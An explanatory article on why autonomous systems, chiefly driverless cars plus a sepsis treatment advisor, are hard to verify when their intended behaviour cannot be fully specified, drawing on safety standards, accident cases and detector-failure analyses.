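# Why autonomous systems are hard to verify for safety when their intended behaviour is poorly defined

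## What does it mean to verify that an autonomous system is safe?

Autonomous systems are machines that can operate without human control, such as driverless trains and taxis, delivery drones and some factory robots. Verifying such a system means checking it against a specification, which is an explicit and precise statement of what the system must do. Engineers have long verified brakes, aircraft controls and railway signals this way. For many autonomous systems, though, people most want to prevent some harm, such as a car hitting a pedestrian, and it is not obvious how to express that goal in quantities a machine can measure.

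Some autonomous systems largely avoid this difficulty. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the Docklands Light Railway in London, where physical barriers keep people off the tracks and a signalling system controls the traffic. A car on a public road lacks these controls, and its objectives "can only be partially, or implicitly, defined". A person driving from York to London fills in the missing details on the way. The builders of a machine for the same trip must settle those details beforehand or leave them to machine learning, in which a program learns a task from examples without anyone stating the objective directly. The difference between a system's intended behaviour and its specified behaviour is called the semantic gap.

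### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification was the right one. NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation*, a section of the agency's systems engineering handbook, describes verification as showing that the product complies with every "shall" statement in its requirements document. Validation means showing that the product does its intended job in its intended environment. A companion section, *Product Verification*, expresses the difference as two questions, "Was the end product realized right?" for verification and "Was the right end product realized?" for validation.

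One of the handbook's examples is a very simple requirement that a safety arming pin carry a red flag with the words "Remove Before Flight" in black letters. An inspector verifies this by looking at the pin. The inspection can't show whether a red flag is a good way to stop a crew from leaving the pin in.

NASA lists inspection, analysis, demonstration and test as methods of verification. All four compare the product with something already written down. When a test team finds a discrepancy, meaning a departure from the required or expected result, it should stop and file a report. But the team can identify a discrepancy only if someone has stated what result to expect. Otherwise, it can collect plenty of data without verifying anything.

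### From a harm to a test

The conventional method of verifying safety starts with a possible harm and works backwards to a list of checks. It can be applied, for example, to an electronic brake controller, which reads the position of the brake pedal and sets the pressure at each wheel.

The harm is that the car runs into something and people get hurt. The hazard is a condition of the whole vehicle that can lead to that harm. In *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, Hawkins, Habli and Kelly give the example of unintended release of braking. The engineers derive a safety goal from the hazard, for instance that the brakes shall not release while the driver is pressing the pedal. They also grade how strictly they must pursue that goal. Carmakers use a scale from A to D, with D the most stringent, taken from ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic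 systems in road vehicles.

A safety goal is still too general to test on a single part, so the engineers split it into component requirements. One requires the pressure at each wheel to come within 5 per cent of the commanded pressure in 150 milliseconds. Another requires the pedal to have two position sensors, and the controller to switch to a backup circuit if their readings differ by more than two degrees. A technician can then put the controller on a bench, press the pedal and read a gauge.

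The chain works because it ends at the operational level, where behaviour is stated in quantities that the system can measure or control, such as pedal angle, pressure and time. The designers set the acceptable values themselves, so a fault in such a device shows up as a measurable departure from a stated value. The vocabulary volume of ISO 26262, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), builds on the same idea. It defines an error as a discrepancy between a computed, observed or measured value and "the true, specified or theoretically correct value", a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause a part to fail, and a failure as the end of the part's intended behaviour because of a fault.

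A device can often check itself for faults while in use. In an example from ISO, a system compares two temperature sensors. If they differ by 5 °C or more, it treats this as a fault and switches to a safe state. The check doesn't require an outside measurement of the real temperature. However, ISO notes that if both sensors fail in the same way, the difference stays under 5 °C and the system doesn't detect the fault. Engineers try to make this less likely by using two different kinds of sensor, although different designs do not guarantee independent failures. Undetected shared failures are a smaller problem when the sensors measure a brake pedal than when they measure a street.

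### The 4+1 principles

A sound chain needs more than meeting the component requirements. Hawkins and his co-authors, all at the University of York, examined the software safety standards for aircraft, railways and cars. The standards differ considerably in their terms and demands, but the researchers identified principles that they consider common to all of them. These are called the "4+1" principles because there are four, plus one that applies across the others.

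The first principle is that software safety requirements shall address the software's contribution to system hazards. These requirements have to be concrete. For example, some infusion pumps, which feed drugs into a patient at a set rate, had software that could read a single keystroke as several, so that 10 mL per hour became 100. Unlike a requirement that the software be "correct", a requirement that named the misread keystroke would have drawn attention to this failure.

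The second principle is that engineers must preserve the intent of the requirements as they break them down into more detailed ones. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate it with a Lufthansa Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in heavy rain on 14 September 1993. The high-level requirement was sound, since it said that the spoilers and thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after landing, must not deploy in the air. The software needed measurable signs that the aircraft was on the ground, so the designers chose weight on the landing gear and wheel speed. In simplified form, the spoilers would deploy if both main landing gear carried a set weight or if the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots, while the thrust reversers required the weight condition to be met.

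The crew expected a crosswind and banked the aircraft to the right. The wind came from behind instead, and the aircraft touched down still banked, with weight on only one landing gear. The wheel on that side slid over the water and did not spin up to 72 knots. Neither condition was met, so the software did not activate either device, and the pilots had no way to override it. The aircraft left the runway and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died.

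The software had worked exactly as specified, and a team verifying it against its detailed requirements would have correctly passed it. It used weight and wheel speed to determine whether the aircraft was on the ground, which worked well on ordinary landings but gave the wrong result on that runway. Hawkins and colleagues class this as a problem of validation that recurs at every level of detail. Putting all the necessary information into the first requirement would solve it in theory, but they think this is impossible in practice because some of the detail depends on design decisions that nobody has made yet.

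The third principle, that the software shall satisfy its safety requirements, is verification in the narrow sense. An example is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999, probably because the software shut down the descent engines too early. The tests had not adequately checked how the software handled brief, false touchdown signals.

The fourth is that engineers must identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour that the design itself introduces. In 2005, the crew of a Boeing 777 flying out of Perth faced false indications and dangerous autopilot activity, which were traced to an accelerometer that had failed four years earlier. The software had correctly ignored the broken accelerometer and used a backup, but after a restart it no longer treated the first one as faulty. When the backup also failed, the software used the first accelerometer's bad readings.

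The "+1" principle is that confidence in the other four must rest on evidence proportionate to how much the software contributes to the risk. A flight computer whose failure could cause the crew to lose control of the aircraft needs much stronger evidence than software backed up by an independent, hard-wired system. The principles distil standards and practice, and the accidents illustrate them but don't measure how often each one fails. They are still hard to fault as a description of what a good chain of requirements has to achieve. Autonomy causes trouble for the first and second principles, which assume that somebody can turn a hazard into concrete requirements without losing the intent. The intent at Warsaw was "on the ground", which seems much easier to define precisely than "clear of pedestrians".

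### Inside an automated driving system

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without a human driver. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (ISO and SAE International, 2021) includes in that task steering, speed control, watching the surroundings, responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres and signalling to others, but not choosing the destination.

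McDermid and colleagues describe autonomous systems as a cycle of four stages: sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. Sensing measures the environment directly, and understanding derives more abstract properties from those measurements. In their example, a barometer measures air pressure, and a computer can derive altitude from it after correcting for temperature and weather. A car's sensors are typically cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), and a derived property might be "cyclist, 20 metres ahead, moving left". The measurements and derived properties together make up the world model, the system's internal picture of its surroundings. In the deciding stage, the system uses this model to choose a course of action, and in the acting stage it steers, brakes or signals. The action changes the scene, and the cycle starts again.

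Separating understanding from decision-making distinguishes two kinds of failure. An error in the world model can lead to a hazardous decision, or the system can make a bad decision even though its world model is perfect. A brake controller has almost no understanding stage, because the pedal angle is already the quantity it needs. In a driving system, much of the difficulty is in the understanding stage, and developers often use machine learning for it.

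Developers make verification easier by restricting a driving system to an operational design domain, the set of places and conditions in which it is designed to work. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) lists restrictions that can apply, including weather, geography, time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic and road features. ASAM, a standards organisation for the car industry, contrasts a slow urban shuttle, which might be limited to a few fixed routes shared with pedestrians and cyclists, with a motorway system that might work only on four-lane divided roads in the dry.

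Under guidance from the University of York, developers who name a domain have to show that the vehicle operates safely inside it, detects when the conditions no longer hold, and then either hands control to a human driver or reaches a minimal risk condition. This is the stable stopped state that an automated driving system is meant to reach when it cannot or should not continue. A system for dry roads therefore also needs a way to detect that the road is wet.

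A United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The draft from that spring required manufacturers to describe the geographic limits, road types, weather, lighting and other road users within a vehicle's operational design domain, according to a summary by the law firm Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). An operational design domain therefore specifies the conditions in which the vehicle will drive. It can exclude snow or motorways, but a city taxi's domain has to include pedestrians, and the specification does not settle how the car should behave when it meets one.

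### Malfunction and functional insufficiency

A system can be unsafe because something in it has broken, or because it was never good enough for the situation. In a malfunction, a part fails to do what it was specified to do. ISO and SAE International describe an automated driving system that relies on a person on board to take over on request. When one of its radar sensors fails, the system can no longer reliably detect objects in its path, so it asks the person to take over, slows down, and keeps driving for several seconds while the person gets ready. The conventional chain covers this case well because the designers knew what a working radar should deliver, wrote a check for it, and specified a response.

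A functional insufficiency is a shortfall in a system's specification or performance that can make the system unsafe even when no part is broken. ISO (2022) gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard on a highway. The camera works and the processor runs its program without a fault, but the program is not accurate enough for that sign in those circumstances. The circumstances that turn an insufficiency into hazardous behaviour are called the triggering condition. On another road, the same car might drive for years without incident.

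ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Its part on system-level development expressly excludes their nominal performance, meaning how well they do their job when nothing is wrong (ISO, 2018). ISO states that the series assumes the intended functionality is safe and addresses faults that cause deviations from it. This is reasonable for a brake controller, because slowing the car when the driver presses the pedal is a safe intention and most of the danger comes from parts that break. For a system that has to recognise people in the street, this approach leaves out a large share of the risk. ISO wrote a separate standard, ISO 21448, for functional insufficiencies.

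One problem with applying the brake controller's chain to automated driving is that the harm at the top has no counterpart among the quantities at the bottom. A brake controller holds a commanded pressure and a measured one, and the hazard is roughly a difference between them. An automated driving system holds pixels, distances, lists of objects and planned paths, none of which is the same thing as a person actually standing in the road.

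The second problem is an error that the system cannot detect. Suppose that its sensors and software work as specified but it still fails to report the person, which is called a missed detection. The world model then has no internal gap or inconsistency, although it omits the person. This is an error by ISO's definition because a true value exists. That value is the ground truth, meaning what was really there, established independently of the system. The car has no copy of it to compare with its world model.

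## Why can the intended behaviour not be written down completely in advance?

The designers of the Airbus that crashed at Warsaw knew what they wanted the spoilers to do but had difficulty finding measurements that matched. The designers of a self-driving city taxi have an earlier problem, because nobody has worked out in full what the car should do. Most people recognise good driving when they see it but couldn't write it out as a list of instructions.

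*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) describes a semantic gap, which arises when people's "implicit and ambiguous intentions" for a system are more diverse than its explicit specification. Any complex system can have this gap, but the paper argues that it is far harder to close when the environment is open, the system is complex and people hand decisions over to it. It calls these the gap's three root causes. The argument rests on a close analysis of two systems, so it explains how the gap arises but does not measure how much harm it does.

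### The three root causes

Nobody can list everything a driverless car will meet on a city street, and any list would go out of date. Suppose engineers specify how the car should treat pedestrians and bicycles, and then a hire company puts thousands of electric scooters on the streets. A scooter rider stands upright like a pedestrian but moves as fast as a bicycle, so neither set of requirements fits well. Pedestrians might also learn that driverless cars always give way, and start stepping out in front of them. According to *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020), certification often relies on the assumption that a system has a finite set of hazards, which can all be identified beforehand and will not change during the system's life. This assumption is fairly reasonable for a brake controller but doubtful for a car on a city street.

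The complexity of the system matters because technical decisions deep inside it can change how the car drives. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz et al., 2026) describes two ways for the software to predict what other drivers will do. It can assume they will react to the car's plan, which leads to more aggressive driving because the plan depends on others making room. Or it can predict their movements without regard to the plan, which leads to more passive driving. An engineer might choose between these methods on technical grounds, yet the choice affects how the car merges onto a busy road. It is hard to write a requirement about assertiveness before anyone has seen that effect.

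When an autonomous system takes over decisions from a person, that person is no longer there to fill in what the specification left out. Ullrich and colleagues describe a street with a clear lane ahead, a school on the right and a school bus waiting on the left. School has just finished, so children may come out between parked cars, and the speed limit may be too fast. The sensors detect much the same free space as they would on a motorway with a queue in the next lane. A human driver slows down outside the school without being told to, and might not do so on a public holiday. To get the same behaviour from a car, engineers have to notice that drivers do this and then decide which facts should trigger it. Burton and colleagues add that, with no driver to take over, the specification must cover what the car does in every situation, including those where it cannot reach a completely safe state.

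### What is missing from the specification

A specification can be incomplete because it leaves out a situation, uses vague words, or sets conflicting goals, and each problem needs a different remedy.

Engineers can learn from experience about situations that nobody listed. Under ISO 21448, they keep searching for triggering conditions, and when they find one they change the design or restrict where the system operates. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, expect that some unknown triggering conditions will inevitably remain in systems this complex. Engineers can easily anticipate that lighting will affect a camera, but a particular combination of events on the road and conditions inside the software is much harder to anticipate. However long the list gets, they can't tell from it whether it is complete.

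The actions of other road users are especially hard to list. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur et al., 2022) cites advice in the Highway Code, the official guide to Britain's road rules, that a driver should not pull out in a way that makes another driver slow down. Whether an automated car complies depends partly on what the other driver does next. Engineers therefore have to assume limits on other people's behaviour, and any safety argument that relies on those limits is in doubt when someone exceeds them.

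Vague words are a problem even in situations that everyone foresees. Rule 163 of the Highway Code advises overtaking drivers to move back to the left as soon as they can, "but do not cut in". Learners pick up from an instructor what counts as cutting in, but a machine needs a distance, which should presumably be longer at higher speeds and on wet roads. "Safe distance" and "due care" pose the same problem. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, describes how researchers translated some German overtaking rules into logic. One rule forbids a driver who changes lanes from endangering anyone behind, and the researchers had to define "endangered" before they could formalise the rule. The volume of text is another obstacle. Britain's Rules of the Air, which govern pilots, run to about 15,000 words, and a team that checked an unmanned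 aircraft's control system against them formalised only three short passages.

A manufacturer can always make a vague rule precise by choosing a number. If it decides that returning to the lane less than 15 metres ahead of another car counts as cutting in, its engineers can verify that the car never does so. Whether 15 metres matches what people meant by cutting in is a question of validation, and the answer may change because ideas of reasonable care follow social norms.

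Goals can conflict even when each of them is precise. In an example from Burton and colleagues, a car can get round an obstacle in its lane only by crossing a solid line, which breaks a traffic law. Staying behind the obstacle holds up traffic and could lead to a rear-end collision, because other drivers expect the car to go round. According to *Autonomics* (2019), it is hard to specify even one simple goal for a complex autonomous system, and extremely difficult to specify how the system should balance competing goals across many circumstances. Engineers can attach weights and priorities to the goals and then test how often each outcome occurs, but testing can't determine how much delay justifies breaking a rule. Someone with the authority to do so has to decide that, and manufacturers and regulators may not agree on how much risk is tolerable.

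### Learning from examples

Engineers who can't define a pedestrian in terms of pixels can use machine learning instead. They collect images, have people mark the pedestrians in them, and train a neural network, a program whose many numerical settings are adjusted until its output resembles the marks. Nobody has to write the rule, but Burton and colleagues argue that the difficulty comes back when someone has to verify the result.

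A trained network gives probabilities instead of a plain yes or no. In one hypothetical example, a network gives an 83 per cent probability that part of a video frame contains a pedestrian. In the next frame, which looks the same to a human, it gives 26 per cent for a pedestrian and 67 per cent for a road sign. Engineers could read a hand-written rule and compare it with what they meant, but a network's calculations are hard to decipher. They must therefore show, largely from its outputs in the cases they test, that the learned behaviour matches an intention that nobody wrote down.

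The training examples contain part of the intention, because people chose and labelled them. But they don't specify whether a single bad frame matters, or what the network should do with a person unlike anyone in the images. High accuracy doesn't resolve these questions either. Burton and colleagues accept that some networks can classify vehicles and pedestrians better than people can, which makes learning a good way to build a detector, but engineers still need to decide what performance to require of it. Sogokon and colleagues note that neural networks typically have no specification of their own, even when the whole vehicle has one.

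Written requirements can also fall behind a system that keeps learning. *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (Saeeda and Abraham, 2026) examines "requirements debt", the accumulation of incomplete, ambiguous or outdated requirements that someone will have to sort out later, in the software that interprets a car's surroundings. It is based on interviews between March and June 2025 with 13 practitioners and three researchers from 13 companies, including Volvo, Scania and Aptiv, and three research institutes.

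When developers retrain or extend a model, the documents can stop matching what the system does, a problem called semantic drift. Developers may also leave out requirements that everyone assumes. For example, when a system that used to detect objects starts predicting their paths as well, it needs standards for the accuracy, confidence and speed of those predictions. If nobody writes them down, testers have no criterion for passing or failing the new function. Updates can also arrive faster than teams can verify them, which leaves a backlog of untested behaviour.

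A machine-learning engineer in the study said the main requirement was to make sure that any loss of performance is "justified by an improvement somewhere else that may be more important". A new version might detect more pedestrians at night but fewer in fog, for instance, and the requirement doesn't specify which matters more. The conflict between goals therefore comes up again with each new version.

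Sixteen interviews, mostly about the Swedish car industry, suggest that the gap can widen after the first specification is complete. They can't establish how common these problems are, and the study did not measure the problems' effect on safety. Developers have not generally adopted special methods to deal with the gap. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025) surveyed developers about 51 autonomous components. The developers had specified 31 of these components in the same way as ordinary ones, and they used natural language more than twice as often as formal notation.

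### The same gap in a hospital

Burton and colleagues' second case is AI Clinician, a system that other researchers described in 2018. It advises intensive care doctors on treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. About 20 per cent of intensive care patients with sepsis die within 90 days. Doctors raise a patient's blood pressure with intravenous fluids and with drugs called vasopressors, but disagree about the right balance between the two. Large volumes of fluid may increase mortality, while vasopressors are powerful and require close supervision.

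For each four-hour step, the system uses 48 variables from the patient's electronic record to assign the patient to one of 750 states. It then recommends one of five dose levels for fluids and one of five for vasopressors, from none to the highest quarter of doses. Its developers used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions tend to lead to outcomes with high scores. They modelled treatment as a Markov decision process, so each recommendation depends only on the patient's present state, not on how the patient reached it. Overall, the system recommended more vasopressors and less fluid than patients had received.

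The system is meant to treat and cure the patient, but its developers specified a preference for actions that would probably move the patient to a higher-scoring state. The two goals overlap a good deal, though a doctor also uses the patient's history and a physical examination. For example, some fluid losses never enter the electronic record, so the system might recommend more fluid for a patient who a doctor can see already has too much. Doctors also tend to change a treatment gradually, which may be good for patients, but the system has no such tendency unless someone programs it in.

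All three root causes apply here. New treatments and infections keep changing the environment, the learned policy is complex, and part of the decision passes to a machine. The doctor formally keeps the final say, but may have little real control on a busy ward. Doctors gain little from the system if they form their own opinion each time, but if they accept its recommendations without question, they have in effect handed over the decision.

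The system is also hard to verify. The most direct test would follow its advice for some patients and compare their outcomes with those of others on standard treatment, but this could endanger patients if the advice is bad. The developers instead used past records to estimate how the system's recommendations would have compared with the doctors' decisions. They modelled the doctors' decisions as a Markov decision process too, so the comparison left out the same history and bedside observations as the system, and the developers could not use it to tell whether omitting them mattered.

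### Human drivers have no complete specification either

One objection is that society already licenses people to drive after a fairly short test, without a complete specification of good driving. Michael Sivak and Brandon Schoettle, transport researchers quoted in the University of Michigan's *Driver's licenses for self-driving cars?*, propose that self-driving vehicles should have to pass a licensing test "just like people". They note that most such tests cover vision, knowledge of the rules and physical driving skills. A developer of autonomous shuttles similarly argues in the World Economic Forum's *Self-driving cars could have to pass a driving test* (2018) that the public should judge the cars by test results, as it does medicines. Henry Liu, interviewed by Fortune (2024), wants a test in the United States to keep poorly performing vehicles off the road, though he accepts that no test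 could prevent every crash.

These proposals treat passing a test as a minimum requirement, which is easy to defend. The claim that passing would be enough is much stronger, and the usual objection is that a driving test measures only a small part of what makes a person fit to drive. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* points out that licensing assumes many human capabilities without testing them. An examiner doesn't check whether a candidate can recognise a child in a dinosaur costume, or knows that a child may run after a ball that rolls into the road. The minimum age partly makes up for this. A 12-year-old who drove perfectly would still not get a licence, because the authorities want maturity as well as skill, but there is no equivalent of a minimum age for a car's software.

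The examiner also supplies part of the missing specification. Sogokon and colleagues observe that examiners apply their own interpretation of the Highway Code and watch for violations of it. Abeywickrama and colleagues add that much of driving instruction covers special cases, and that much of the testing checks whether learners interpret the rules uniformly. This works because the examiner and the candidate already share most of their understanding of the world. A car can drive the test route as a person would, but through a different process, and then behave differently on the next street.

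Even for people, driving tests are a poor way to screen out unsafe drivers. *How might Driver Licensing and Vehicle Registration evolve* (2022) quotes an Australian parliamentary committee, which found in 1982 that no existing test could exclude drivers likely to crash without also excluding very large numbers who would have had no accidents. Licensing appears to depend heavily on the abilities people already have and on what they learn afterwards.

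The objection does show that a complete specification shouldn't be required before any automated car may drive, since human driving is useful and tolerably safe without one. But developers can't assume that an automated car has common sense, so they need other evidence that it will drive safely.

### Narrowing the domain

Developers can also limit what the car has to do, and Burton and colleagues describe a restriction for each root cause. To simplify the environment, developers confine a motorway system to certain stretches of road and certain weather conditions and forbid it to overtake, or they confine a city system to an area they have detailed maps and test data for. To simplify the system, they use machine learning only for well-defined tasks with a limited effect on safety, and check its results against other sensors. To hand fewer decisions to the car, they keep a human supervisor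 or have the car stop at the side of the road when a situation is ambiguous and potentially critical.

Restricting a system works best when it removes a whole kind of behaviour. A car that never overtakes doesn't need a definition of cutting in when it moves back to the left. The Docklands Light Railway, with its barriers and signals, is about as restricted as such a system can be. Some tasks are also easier to specify than others. Burton and McDermid contrast a system that reads traffic signs and warns about speed limits with one that recognises pedestrians for automated driving in a city, where it is much less certain what to require.

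Limiting a system to certain areas and weather reduces the situations it will meet, but does less to specify how it should behave in the rest. A driverless taxi that stays within 20 square miles and never drives in snow still has to judge a safe distance from a cyclist and deal with blocked lanes and school buses. Abeywickrama and colleagues say that most systems being considered for deployment depend on a carefully defined operating domain to make specification tractable, and that specification remains difficult even then. The limits also cover only the conditions that somebody thought to mention, so a domain defined by roads, weather and lighting may not exclude a street carnival.

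The main drawback of restricting a system is that it becomes less useful. A motorway system that can't overtake stays behind every slow lorry, and one that needs a supervisor doesn't free that person to do anything else. A taxi that stops whenever the scene is ambiguous will strand passengers and block traffic, and its designers still have to specify where it may safely stop. Checking machine learning against other sensors lets the system do more, but it requires many more components and costs more. The same trade-off applies to AI Clinician, whose developers limited it to two treatments for one group of patients. Burton and colleagues think this narrow focus is probably beneficial, although restricting such systems also limits how many deaths from sepsis they could prevent.

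Developers have good commercial reasons to loosen the limits. Burton and colleagues expect them to do so gradually as evidence accumulates, and to amend the specification after seeing how the cars behave in use. Each extension, such as to a new city or to night driving, brings back situations and judgements that engineers could leave out when the domain was narrower.

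## Why is "do not hit a pedestrian" hard to turn into requirements on the system's parts?

The brake controller's engineers started with a harm and ended with pressures and times that a technician could read off a gauge. The same method can start with "do not hit a pedestrian", and the first steps go well. Suppose a car is driving through a town at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, and a person is standing in its lane. The system needs half a second to detect the person, decide to brake and build up brake pressure. The car then slows at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. Its stopping distance is the distance it covers during the delay plus the distance it covers while braking:

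13.9 × 0.5 + 13.9² ÷ (2 × 7) = 6.9 + 13.8 = 20.7 metres

The detector, the software that finds objects in the sensor data, therefore has to report the person at least 20.7 metres ahead of the bumper. If it first reports the person at 15 metres, the car is still travelling at about 32 km/h when it reaches them.

The same calculation gives requirements for accuracy and speed. If the detector can overestimate a person's distance by half a metre, it needs a range of 21.2 metres instead. A sideways error can matter more, because half a metre may separate someone on the kerb from someone in the lane. Brakes like those in the earlier example use 0.15 seconds of the 0.5-second delay, which leaves 0.35 seconds for everything else. A camera that takes ten pictures a second takes only three or four in that time, so the software can't wait for many pictures to confirm a detection before it brakes.

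An engineer could write these figures down and test a detector against them. But they rest on several assumptions besides the obvious one that the car brakes in a straight line.

| Assumption | Value in the example | What changes if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 50 km/h | At 60 km/h the car needs 28.2 m |
| Delay before the brakes act | 0.5 s | Every extra 0.1 s adds 1.4 m |
| Road grip | Braking at 7 m/s² on a dry, level road | At 4 m/s² on a wet road the car needs 31.1 m |
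| Pedestrian's movement | Standing still | Someone walking at 1.4 m/s covers 3.5 m in the 2.5 s that the car takes to stop |
| View | Nothing in the way | If the person first appears 12 m ahead, the car can stop in time only from about 36 km/h or less |
| What counts as a pedestrian | An adult on foot | The detector may not report a wheelchair user or someone lying in the road |

Several of these have little to do with the detector. Rain increases the range it needs by half without changing the detector itself. No detector can report a person who is still behind a parked van, so that case requires the planning software to limit the car's speed. The definition of a pedestrian does concern the detector, but it isn't a number. Before a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, for instance, the software classified a woman as an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle.

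The most awkward assumption is about how pedestrians will walk. A person on the pavement two metres from the car's path could step into it within a second and a half, before the car can stop. A car that braked for everyone that close would hardly move in a busy street, so the system has to predict who will step out. A detector's output can be checked against where a person actually is, but Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023) point out in *STEAM & MoSAFE* that prediction has no such ground truth, because it should reflect the range of plausible futures and only one of them happens.

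### One miss rate, very different odds

Suppose the engineers accept all these assumptions and buy a detector with a detection rate of 95 per cent, meaning that it misses a person in 5 per cent of frames. If the car has ten frames in which it could still react, how likely is the detector to miss the person in all ten?

If each miss is independent of the others, the chance that a detector with a 5 per cent miss rate misses a person in all of ten frames is 0.05^10, or about 1 in 10 trillion. If the misses are fully correlated, so that the detector misses a given person either in every frame or in none, the chance is 1 in 20. The detector's data sheet would give the same 5 per cent miss rate in both cases.

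Real detectors presumably fall somewhere in between. A detector might never find 1 per cent of people, perhaps because their clothes match the background, and miss everyone else in about 4 per cent of frames at random. Its overall miss rate would still be 5 per cent. Engineers should expect some correlation between misses, because frames a tenth of a second apart show the same person in the same clothes and light. Testing on more unrelated pictures would make the 5 per cent figure more certain, but it wouldn't show how concentrated the misses are on particular people.

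The consequences of missing someone in every frame depend on where the car is and how fast it is going, so the chance of such a miss isn't enough to give an accident rate. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, modelled a car that moves at random between eight states: fast or slow, at an intersection or between intersections, and braking for a hazard or not. They took the rates of moving between states from recordings of human driving. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of overlooking each hazard, the modelled car had roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident in 9,100 hours. They then confined the same failure to one braking state at a time. It added more risk between intersections at high speed, but more risk at intersections at low speed.

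The comparison is more useful than the absolute figures because the model relies on assumed values for things that are hard to measure, such as how often a late detection ends in a crash. The model also covers only collisions between four-wheeled vehicles. It counts any speed below 15 metres per second as slow, and slow accidents as minor. The car in the stopping-distance example would count as slow, but hitting a pedestrian at that speed is not a minor accident.

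### How many misses in a row are too many?

A requirement could instead limit the pattern of misses. Czarnecki and Kuwajima propose this in STEAM, a refinement of the cause-and-effect model in ISO 21448, the standard for functional insufficiencies. In STEAM, a sequence of errors over time can be hazardous. If the detector loses an obstacle for one frame, the car stops braking for a tenth of a second and then brakes slightly harder to compensate. If the detector loses the obstacle for too long, even full braking can't compensate. The companion method, MoSAFE, calculates how long is too long by starting at the collision and working backwards through the system.

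In the worked example, a car approaches a stopped vehicle at 15 metres per second. It plans to brake gently and stop five metres behind the vehicle, which takes 15 seconds, or 150 frames. Whenever the system fails to detect the vehicle, the car stops braking and may speed up again. When the system detects the vehicle again, the car brakes as hard as necessary, up to 8 m/s².

A requirement on the detector can be derived by working backwards from the collision to the braking, and then to the detector. The car can't hit the vehicle if interruptions to braking total less than 1.97 seconds, whenever they happen. Each frame the detector misses takes away a tenth of a second of braking, so fewer than 19 misses in the 150 frames are safe. Above 1.97 seconds, the outcome also depends on when the interruptions happen. In one case, two interruptions totalling 4 seconds lead to a collision at 6 metres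 per second, and so does a single interruption of 2.39 seconds at the worst moment. The limit of 19 assumes the worst timing, so many sequences with more misses would be harmless.

A tracker between the detector and the planner follows each object from frame to frame and keeps it on the list for a while after the detector loses it. The tracker can make up for some misses but doesn't add any, so the limit still holds.

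The researchers then tried the method on a working set of driving software in a detailed simulator. They calculated that the car could safely miss 16 frames, nine of which the tracker would absorb. To test this, they deleted the stopped vehicle from the detector's output for between 23 and 27 consecutive frames, at the worst moment, and ran each length 100 times. The car never crashed with 23 missing frames, but it crashed in 17 per cent of runs with 24 and in every run with 27. The calculation was cautious mainly because it assumed the car would accelerate as hard as it could while it had lost the vehicle. A normal stop in this test took 56 frames, so raising the miss rate from 41 to 43 per cent raised the crash rate from zero to 17 per cent.

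The detector's requirement then becomes a limit on the probability of 24 or more misses in any 56 consecutive frames. This is a much better requirement than a detection rate because it follows from the conditions for a collision. However, it holds only for one approach speed, one set of brakes, one tracker and a stopped vehicle. A pedestrian who can step sideways would need a separate analysis.

The derivation also stops at the neural network, because nobody can work backwards through it to the images that would cause such a run. Engineers have to measure how often the runs occur in each kind of weather and scenery instead. ISO 21448 asks them to identify the triggering conditions, but Czarnecki and Kuwajima doubt that this is always possible or even necessary, since a miss may depend on image noise that no one can describe. They also say their method doesn't suit systems made up mainly of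 neural networks, whose parts exchange numbers that people can't interpret.

### A pedestrian lost and found

Missing a few frames can do more harm than interrupting the braking, because the planner may choose a new path in the meantime. Pham, Yang and Yang (2024), in *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, found such a case in Apollo 7.0, Baidu's open-source driving system. Fuzzing searches for failures by making random changes to a test and keeping those that look promising.

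The search began with ten simulated street scenes, each with one obstacle. The program then added, removed, swapped, moved or turned pedestrians, vehicles and animals, or changed their speed. In most runs, it kept a change if the new scene activated parts of Apollo's neural networks that the old one had not. In the others, it kept a change if Apollo missed more of the obstacles. The object positions in the simulator served as the ground truth. There were 1,200 five-second rounds: 300 with the camera alone, 300 with lidar alone and 600 with both. With both sensors and the first search rule, Apollo typically reported vehicles in about 80 per cent of frames and pedestrians in about 30 per cent.

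Pham and colleagues chose rounds with misses close to the car's path and let them run for up to 45 seconds. They describe eight collisions, one needless stop and four cases where the car ended up in the wrong place. These add up to 13, but they give the total as 11 rounds.

In one of the collisions, Apollo detected a pedestrian and planned a path that allowed for them. It then lost the pedestrian for a few frames and planned a new path as if nobody were there. Over the four seconds before it began to detect the pedestrian reliably again, it reported them in 45 per cent of frames. Reliable detection returned about half a second before the impact, and Apollo braked, but too late. In the stopping-distance example, half a second is the whole delay before the brakes act.

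That is a poor detection rate, but Apollo would have passed a test that only checked whether it had detected the pedestrian before the crash. It is also hard to say which part should have had a stricter requirement. The planner avoided the obstacles on its list. A tracker that kept pedestrians in memory for longer might have prevented the crash, but it would also keep false detections for longer, so the car would brake more often for pedestrians who aren't there. Pham and colleagues conclude that a chain of errors in different parts often caused these failures.

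The eight collisions show that the sequence of events is possible in a complete driving system, but they can't be turned into an accident rate, because the program was searching for problems. The tests were also limited to a single simulated block in Sunnyvale, California, and a version of Apollo from December 2021.

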